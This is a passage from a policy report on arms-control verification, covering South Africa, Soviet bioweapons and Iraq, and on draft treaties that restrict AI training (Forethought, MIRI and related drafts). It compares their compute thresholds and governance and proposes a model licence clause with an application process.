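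The calculation also had to include uranium left in thousands of waste drums on a hillside. If the plants had made 500 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, a 5% error in the calculation would be 25 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb.

In September 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances at two South African enrichment plants, but no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. After President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, the agency added weapons specialists to its team, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos described in the IAEA's bulletin. By September 1993, after counting the uranium used for weapons, it could conclude that the pilot plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium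 was consistent with South Africa's declaration. In August 1994 it confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the six finished weapons and an unfinished seventh, according to South African History Online.

Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspections, told PNNL that the agency would have had to announce the weapons programme itself if de Klerk had not, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. He may be right, but he was speaking with hindsight, and the 1992 report had not concluded that there was a weapons programme. The uranium figures showed an anomaly, which the government then explained.

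South Africa also gave the IAEA a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone", and Perricos thought the country's openness made a great difference. Even so, the IAEA did not include South Africa among the countries with a broader conclusion until its statement for 2010, partly because South Africa only adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002.

A clause should require each party to preserve its production records from before the treaty took effect and to let inspectors test whether those records are genuine, so that verification does not depend on finding old records by luck.

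### The Soviet biological programme: no inspectors at all

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the convention in 1972, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

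In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter the following year, but it had no right to visit the laboratory and so could not establish the cause. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

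Satellites revealed the Krasnoyarsk radar during its construction, but they could not show what was growing in a fermenter inside a vaccine plant.

Inspections might have shortened the deception, but according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq hid most of its own biological weapons programme from inspectors who had almost unlimited powers, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A treaty can't rely on such defections, but it can oblige parties to protect people who report breaches.

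### Why states refuse the inspections that would work

Iraq accepted strong inspections only after a military defeat, and North Korea turned them down. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection because it can endanger the state.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. In each period the first state can pay a cost, k, for a probability λ of obtaining the weapon. The other has a probability τ of detecting the attempt. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the first state has a reason to comply if

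[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the two states preserve by avoiding war or an arms race, and the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered in that period, either because the weapon is finished and becomes known or because the watcher notices in time. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

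As an invented example, let S be 20, G be 200 and k be 1. The watcher needs at least a 32% chance of detecting the project if the project has a 4% chance of success in each period, and at least a 73% chance if the project's chance of success is 8%.

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum transparency needed for an adequate chance of detecting violations the transparency requirement. Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but they may also learn where the air defences are or how the leader travels. If they learn too much, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. This risk sets a maximum on transparency, the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

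If inspections reveal nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is because the inspected state can open up further until the inspecting side is satisfied.

Drafters can look for a stage of the work that is easy to see and where inspections would reveal few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are large, slow and few, while the final assembly of a weapon is quick, could take place at many military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing. They use this difference to defend the 2015 Iran deal, which closely monitored civilian nuclear plants but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

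Inspection technology can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. A later American proposal limited intrusive inspections to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

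### Technology that hides in plain sight

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worse. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Widespread use matters because inspectors may see many unrelated secrets.

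| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspections are necessary but often acceptable (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" for arms control (cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology) |

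They tested this on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because their properties changed over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and of those, only biotechnology had produced an arms control agreement. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show the difficulty. Soviet negotiators in 1978 wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that.

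Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it was for. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast does not rule out a clause on training, because it concerns military applications of AI, and monitoring AI chips would target an earlier and more physical stage.

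### How well the theories fit the cases

Iraq in the late 1990s fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. Saddam had good reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

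The argument is weaker for 1991 to 1995, when Iraq was moving incriminating documents to keep them from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also argue that complete transparency was feasible, because the American-led Iraq Survey Group achieved it after the invasion. But that group worked in an occupied country, so its success does not show that a government in power would have accepted such inspections.

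The model assumes that the watcher may miss cheating but never detects cheating that is not there. Iraq also shows that this is a simplification, because American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was cheating. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms make deals harder to sustain, since a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to do so.

South Africa's openness also fits the theory. The country had already given up its weapons, so inspectors could learn little that an enemy could use. It still let only Perricos and one colleague see the bomb design records. But South Africa was also going through a political transition, and Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). This case alone is not enough to tell which explanation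 accounts for South Africa's openness.

South Africa kept its bombs secret until it had taken them apart, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for longer. Both cases fit poorly with another assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model, that a state that obtains a weapon will reveal it at once to gain bargaining power. A hidden weapon may give a state less bargaining power, but other states cannot count on learning about it when it is finished.

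The North Korean case does little to test either theory. The two sites may have held real military secrets, or North Korea may have feared what the waste would show, and outsiders can't tell which from its refusal.

Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because of its weak verification. This is only partly convincing, because the technology may explain why states could not check the ban, but it did not stop them from agreeing to one. A likely reason is that the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value. If American negotiators assumed that Moscow shared this view, they had little reason to insist on inspections.

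### Detection has to beat breakout

Whether an inspection system is good enough depends on how long a secret project takes. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden project in any year. If the project takes three years, the chance that they miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so they have about a 66% chance of finding it before it is finished. If the project takes one year, they have a 30% chance.

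The other parties also need time to respond. The last column below assumes that they need a full year.

| Length of the project | Found before it is finished | Found with at least a year left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 0% |
| 2 years | 51% | 30% |
| 3 years | 66% | 51% |
| 5 years | 83% | 76% |

These figures assume that failing to find the project in one year does not change the odds of finding it in the next. In practice it often does, because inspectors who overlook a building once may overlook it every year, as they did at Tuwaitha.

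Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them, and that the rest have a 60% chance of discovery each year. The chance in the first year is still 30%, but over three years it rises only to about 47%, and it can never exceed 50%. Independence can also fail in a way that makes discovery more likely, because a growing project may hire more people, buy more equipment and become easier to notice.

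A drafter who cannot get stronger inspections can try to make breakout slower. Suppose a party could finish a secret project in one year because it already has the parts in storage. If the treaty requires it to destroy those parts, and replacing them adds two years, the chance of discovery in the first example rises from 30% to 66% with the same inspections.

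## Draft treaties that reserve AI training to an approved framework

As of December 2026, no treaty in force confines AI training to an agreed framework, and no governments have announced negotiations on one. Researchers wrote the existing drafts to show what such a treaty might contain.

### The state of negotiations

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither includes enforcement or verification, so they are best judged as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

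ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the dialogue. Beijing's calls it an "AI Dialogue" and Washington's a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Washington uses that name because President Trump dislikes the word "AI", and his officials now use "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The treaty drafts use "superintelligence" only for a future AI far more capable than people. Under Washington's current usage, a clause that banned superintelligence without defining it could apply to all AI, including every chatbot.

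Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would contain or when talks would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this commitment. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The commitment concerns how armed forces use trained models, so a state could keep it and still train any model it liked.

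American export controls, by contrast, do bind companies. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls slow a rival's training but don't limit training by American companies, and China did not agree to them.

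The closest thing to a multilateral negotiation on AI arms is the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The talks are in their fourteenth year. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others. A treaty on AI training would be more demanding for the leading powers, because it would restrict their companies as well as their armies.

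### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Researchers have been drafting treaties to limit AI training since 2023, when Miotti and Wasil published a model treaty built around a global compute cap. The cap would ban everyone from developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, also in 2023, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would impose a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow systems. This is the purest form of an exclusive-commitment clause. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately did not address whether governments would accept the moratorium or what legal rules would enact it.

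In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty instead. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they submitted to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The strictness of this licensing system would depend on which risks the auditors considered unacceptable.

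### Forethought's international project

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a plain-English treaty attached. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them so that others can test the idea.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because chipmakers depend on their industries. Members would invest in the project and share its profits. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

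The note gives three versions of what members may not do outside the project:

- In the summary, they ban "all frontier training runs".
- In the detailed proposal, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning research and development on AI itself.
- In the draft treaty, they may train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves the run and can verify that the model will not be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

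Suppose a Japanese company wants to train a drug-discovery model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the summary's version, Japan would breach the treaty by allowing the run, assuming a run of that size counts as "frontier". Under the second version, the run's legality would depend on what the company meant to do with the model. Under the treaty text, the run would be lawful if the project agreed to it.

The choice also affects what inspectors have to establish. Under a complete ban, any frontier run outside the project is a breach, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Under licensing, inspectors have to find out whether the run had permission and then whether the model could do AI research. They would have to judge the model's abilities during training, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

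Licensing would also leave large data centres and experienced staff outside the project, which would shorten breakout time for a government that decided to break the treaty. But companies would keep more of their business, which could make it easier to win support for the treaty.

The treaty text is also looser in that it applies the condition about automating research only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A company that found an efficient enough method could lawfully train an automated AI researcher just below that threshold without seeking approval.

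The text lists major decisions that need a two-thirds vote. Licensing an outside training run and changing the threshold are not on the list, so a simple majority would probably be enough for either. With 52% of the equity and votes allocated by equity, the United States could then approve its own companies' runs and refuse everyone else's. A drafter who wants the commitment to bind the strongest member could add both decisions to the list.

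### What Intelsat required of its members

The note's preferred model is Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. It began under interim arrangements in 1964, and a permanent agreement followed in 1971. Members voted according to their investment, and the United States had by far the largest share in the early years. Forethought borrows the weighted voting, the small founding group and the interim stage.

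The ban on outside training does not come from Intelsat. Under Article XIV(d) of the 1971 agreement, a member that wanted a separate satellite system for international public telecommunications had to give Intelsat the relevant information and consult its Assembly of Parties in advance. The Assembly considered whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. It then issued recommendations, which the member could lawfully ignore. The agreement did not apply to separate systems built solely for national security.

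Intelsat imposed a duty to consult, which is much weaker than an exclusive-commitment clause. In 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were in the American national interest, and four years later the private company PanAmSat had a satellite in orbit.

Intelsat shows that governments will join a body in which one country dominates the voting, but it is little evidence of whether they would join one that forbade them to build their own systems. A drafter should avoid copying Intelsat's security exemption, because in an AI treaty it would let a defence ministry train any model it wanted.

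### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

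The draft sorts new training runs by size:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, which is about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, nobody needs permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval before starting.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden unless the technical body grants an exception.

The draft's top threshold is one-thousandth of Forethought's. MIRI estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The closest precedent in the draft's commentary is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

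The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and forbids such runs above 10²³ FLOP. Many developers of these models have published the parameters, so a treaty cannot stop people from running the models, but it can try to limit how much people improve them.

#### Presuming the worst about unauthorised runs

Article I bans any attempt to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would be very hard to apply on its own, because nobody could safely test for that ability and a developer could always claim to have been building a less capable system.

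Under Article II, the parties must assume that a project has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it breaks the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it. An inspector who finds a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore does not have to prove what it was for. The 1952 defence treaty took the same approach by counting any nuclear fuel above 500 grams a year as weapons material.

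The presumption seems too strong in one respect, because the definition gives the developer no way to rebut it. A weather-forecasting group that miscounted and trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be in the same legal position as a secret military project. The group could face sanctions and, as a last resort, force, which the draft lets parties use in response to credible evidence of a superintelligence project.

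The word "limits" is also unclear. It certainly covers the two bans in Article IV, but if it also covers the approval rule, a university that forgot to report a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would be presumed to be building superintelligence. A safer draft would apply the presumption only to runs that break the bans or to deliberate concealment, and would treat a late report as a lesser breach.

#### Getting approval

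For a run between the two thresholds, the process works as follows.

1. The state reports the run to the technical body before it starts, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. The body's staff examine the data under supervision. If they do not get enough access, the body may refuse the run.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques.
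4. Both must approve in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
5. The technical body may monitor the training, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its capabilities or behaviour look worrying.

The fourth step gives each power a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs. If Chinese inspectors began refusing American applications, American inspectors could do the same, and the ban would in practice start at 10²² FLOP. Fear of retaliation might keep both sides reasonable. Other countries would lack this leverage because they would have no say over American or Chinese laboratories, even though a French laboratory, for example, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

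*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles this differently. A new agency would decide, and the developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. However, the agency could extend this period as often as it liked, and the state could appeal only against excessive delay, so the deadline would not protect developers from deliberate obstruction.

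#### The list of approved techniques

Because a FLOP threshold does not restrict better training methods, the MIRI draft adds a whitelist of AI methods. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer may use only methods on the list. The technical body maintains the list, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The list covers areas including model designs, training algorithms and data preparation, but not techniques, such as prompting, that leave a model's parameters unchanged.

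Because this list is closed, inspectors do not have to argue about whether a new method is dangerous. An unlisted method in the code is a violation, and it may also show that someone has been doing research that another part of the draft restricts.

The list would also exclude new methods that make models safer, until the technical body approved them. It does not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could test a new method on a small model. Only the separate restrictions on research would apply to such tests, and laptop-scale experiments are much harder to police than data centres.

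#### Exceptions

Under Article IV, the technical body may authorise exceptions for medical uses, self-driving cars, safety testing of models and anything else the body's Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. Either member of the Executive Council can block an exception.

The power is useful, since a model that only reads X-rays poses little danger. But the list is open-ended and limited mainly by purpose, and the article sets no maximum size for an exempt run and no end date. A company might train a general chatbot on medical texts with 10²⁶ FLOP and call it medical technology, even though the model could also write software. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar shows how long disagreements about purpose can last. Exceptions would be easier to enforce if each covered only models that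 can perform a single kind of task and had its own FLOP ceiling.

### The clauses side by side

| | Forethought (treaty text) | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred act | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, and unapproved training above 10²² | The same thresholds |
| Framework | A joint project that builds AGI and licenses outside runs | A technical body that supervises permitted runs but does not build frontier AI | A new international agency with a similar role |
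| Exceptions | Approved runs that do not give a model the ability to automate AI research | An open list, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles | A similar open list |
| Who decides | Votes weighted by equity, with 52% for the United States | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs; either country can veto an exception | The agency approves runs; exceptions need two-thirds of a 15-member council |
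| Non-members | Money and access to models if they stay below the threshold; no AI-related trade if they do not | No right to own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence | The same |

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined, so each draft relies on pressure or rewards. Forethought's draft reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. A non-member qualifies if it has verifiably not attempted a run above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked members. The author wants outsiders to gain from the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal the models or race. However, only members could buy frontier chips, which is a strong incentive to join.

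The MIRI draft offers outsiders much less. Parties would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from them, and would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against projects in outsiders' territory. MIRI's reason is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. A country that disagreed would see two rivals agreeing to deny it a technology they already had.

Taiwan is an awkward case for both proposals. It makes most of the world's AI chips, yet Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join, and invites Taiwan and China to become ordinary members. MIRI suggests following nuclear practice, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

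### Concentrated power

Any exclusive framework gives power to whoever controls it. In Forethought's plan, that power would include control of superintelligence. The author lists concentration and abuse of power among the plan's drawbacks compared with regulated private companies, and admits to hesitating on this point.

The note's main answer is that several democracies would restrain one another better than a single government would restrain itself. Under its main proposal, the most important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model and have access to the data centres' kill switches.

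The attached treaty omits the founders' vote and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the same seems to apply to non-member countries. If these non-voting shareholders held 22% of the equity, and the count ignored their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. It could then choose the developer, release the models and amend the treaty on its own. The check on American power therefore depends almost entirely on restoring the founders' vote.

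MIRI's plan leaves less to seize, because the coalition would not build a superintelligence. The worry is surveillance, since governments would track chips, monitor laboratories and question researchers. MIRI concedes that a government could misuse these powers but argues that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. MIRI also proposes narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

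The comparison is persuasive only if someone is likely to build such a system soon. A reader who doubts that will see new police powers with little benefit. International control would also be limited at first, because only two countries would sit on the Executive Council. The variant's 15-member council, with ten elected seats and no vetoes, would spread power more widely, but other states could outvote both the United States and China on rules for American and Chinese industries.

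### Benefits given up

The MIRI draft lists several drawbacks of a ban, including delays to the medicines and cheaper goods that advanced AI might produce, the loss of the American lead, and damage to industry and financial markets. It notes that people could still use existing models and build specialised ones. Its main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field.

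How convincing this argument is depends on how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a much lighter treaty.

One alternative is to continue training now and stop once the danger is clearer. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that stopping too late would mean policing the use of models as well as their training. This is a good reason to set a limit before the danger point, but it does not show that the limit should be 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft describes many of its numbers as guesses.

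Another alternative is a short pause in which AI systems help solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The draft says this might work if the field were much more cautious than it is now, but calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might already be unsafe.

Forethought's project would give up far less, because it would build AGI itself. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it.

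MIRI and Forethought disagree most deeply here. MIRI thinks joint control would not make the work safe, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence. Forethought is betting that a leader without close rivals would have time to be careful. Forethought's plan could still follow MIRI's, since one of MIRI's possible conditions for lifting its ban is a cautious, globally monitored development project.

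### Whether governments would sign

MIRI accepts that the political will for its draft treaty does not exist. Its *Summary* argues that this is often true of a policy until an alarming near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly makes it possible. A finished text would then save time. That is a reasonable case for writing drafts, but it does not indicate when governments might use one.

Forethought argues that joining would serve American interests. Allies would share the cost, supply talented staff and give the project priority access to chips. They could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival. The author doubts such threats are likely today, but argues they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. Allies would also need to apply less pressure if the treaty required little of Washington, which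 is the reason for the 52% figure.

Current American policy conflicts with both plans. VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States, but Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. MIRI's plan would let Chinese inspectors read American laboratories' code. Bessent is unlikely to welcome the inspectors, because he argues that those laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

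Governments also disagree about what the danger is. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes the sharpest division as the one between developed and developing countries. A clause on training is based on the assumption that very powerful models are the main danger, so a government more worried about other harms may see little reason to give up its chips.

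MIRI therefore proposes a staged approach. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits that each could verify.

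The incident channel of September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The announced terms do not require either side to report a training run. Adding that requirement would be a modest next step and could use the existing channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

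## Writing a licence clause for AI training

The published drafts leave much of the licensing detail to annexes that nobody has written. A drafter would normally look to national law for a template, but as of December 2026 no major jurisdiction's published law requires a developer to get a licence before training an AI model.

### What national law requires in 2026

The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model is harmless despite passing the threshold, an option missing from MIRI's draft treaty.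 Developers don't need the Commission's permission to start training, but the Commission can restrict a model or order it off the EU market.

Few other countries use a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea combine one with a definition. Fifteen others rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, as is California's in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt research that stays inside an organisation.

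In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the scheme (quoted in Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, and notes that the administration had not published the framework by October. Even if Conner is right, the government reviews a model only once it exists.

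The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would go much further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and would halt their training and fine-tuning until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Press accounts differ on what approval developers would then need. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval before deployment, while Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes authorisation to develop a model as well. If the second account is right, the bill would create a licence to train.

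The bill is still in committee. Democrats won majorities in November's elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Several rival proposals deal mainly with release. For example, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed an advanced system without taking part in federal testing, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

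### A model clause

The clause below is an example written for this report and does not come from any treaty or published draft. "The Agency" is the treaty's technical body, and "the Council" consists of the member governments. The numbers are also examples.

1. No Party shall carry out a training run above the threshold without a licence, or allow anyone in its territory, or its nationals and companies elsewhere, to do so. The threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP.
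2. The only exceptions are:
   - (a) a run of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, at a declared facility, for a model that can perform only a single task listed in Annex A;
   - (b) a run of up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for safety research, at a declared facility, if the model never leaves the facility and the developer deletes it within 12 months;
   - (c) further training of an existing model, if the new computation comes to no more than 10²² FLOP in any 12 months.

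The developer shall report a run under (a) or (b) to the Agency 30 days before it starts. Exceptions (a) and (b) lapse after three years unless the Council renews them.
3. A national authority that the Agency has certified may license runs of up to ten times the threshold. Only the Agency may license a larger run.
4. The size of a run includes all computation, in floating-point or integer operations, that sets or changes the model's parameters or generates its training data. It includes the training of any earlier model whose parameters the run starts from. Runs count as one if they contribute to the same model or if developers have divided a common project between them.
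5. On 1 January each year the threshold falls to a third of its previous level, but not below 10²² FLOP, unless the Council sets another figure by a two-thirds vote. The Agency may lower it at once for up to 30 days if delay would be dangerous. A run that was lawful when it began may continue for 90 days.

Paragraph 1 bars AI training without a licence, whatever its purpose. It applies to governments, including their armed forces, and to companies that rent chips abroad. A separate article covers the possession of chips, because most of what data centres do with them is lawful.

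The list in paragraph 2 is closed. MIRI's open-ended list is more flexible, but it gives every developer a reason to ask for an exception instead of a licence.

Paragraph 4 covers training runs that are split into parts. Without it, a developer who wanted a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train it in six stages through six companies, each below the threshold. The words "common project" will still cause arguments. Two universities that happen to train similar models should not need a joint licence, so an authority would have to look for shared staff, money, code or chips. Developers also train many small test models before a large run. The clause does not count these models if the developer discards their parameters, even though the lessons from them make the large run more effective. Counting them would be stricter but would force authorities to decide which of a laboratory's past experiments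 had helped.

The reference to integers stops a developer from doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers and claiming that these were not floating-point operations. The Sanders-Casar bill counts both integer and floating-point operations. Precision raises a similar problem, because chips perform more operations per second when each one uses fewer digits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. An annex to the model clause would need a similar rule.

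### From application to appeal

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a general assistant with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is within the national authority's limit of ten times the threshold, so the company applies in Canada.

The developer and the owner of the data centre should apply jointly, since they are often different firms. The application should give the site, the number of chips, the dates, any model the run starts from, the training methods, the data and the security arrangements. Reviewers can then check these details against one another. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations should take about a week on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the company would need to explain a booking for forty days.

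The review can cover the abilities of smaller models built with the same methods, whether the data includes material such as detailed work on dangerous viruses, and whether a thief could copy the model, but it cannot establish what the finished model will be able to do. Companies will worry about their secrets, so MIRI's draft requires officials' access to data to be logged and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. The treaty should also list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline, perhaps 60 days. If a missed deadline counted as approval, applicants would have a reason to swamp the authority with paperwork, so it should instead let the applicant go straight to the appeal body.

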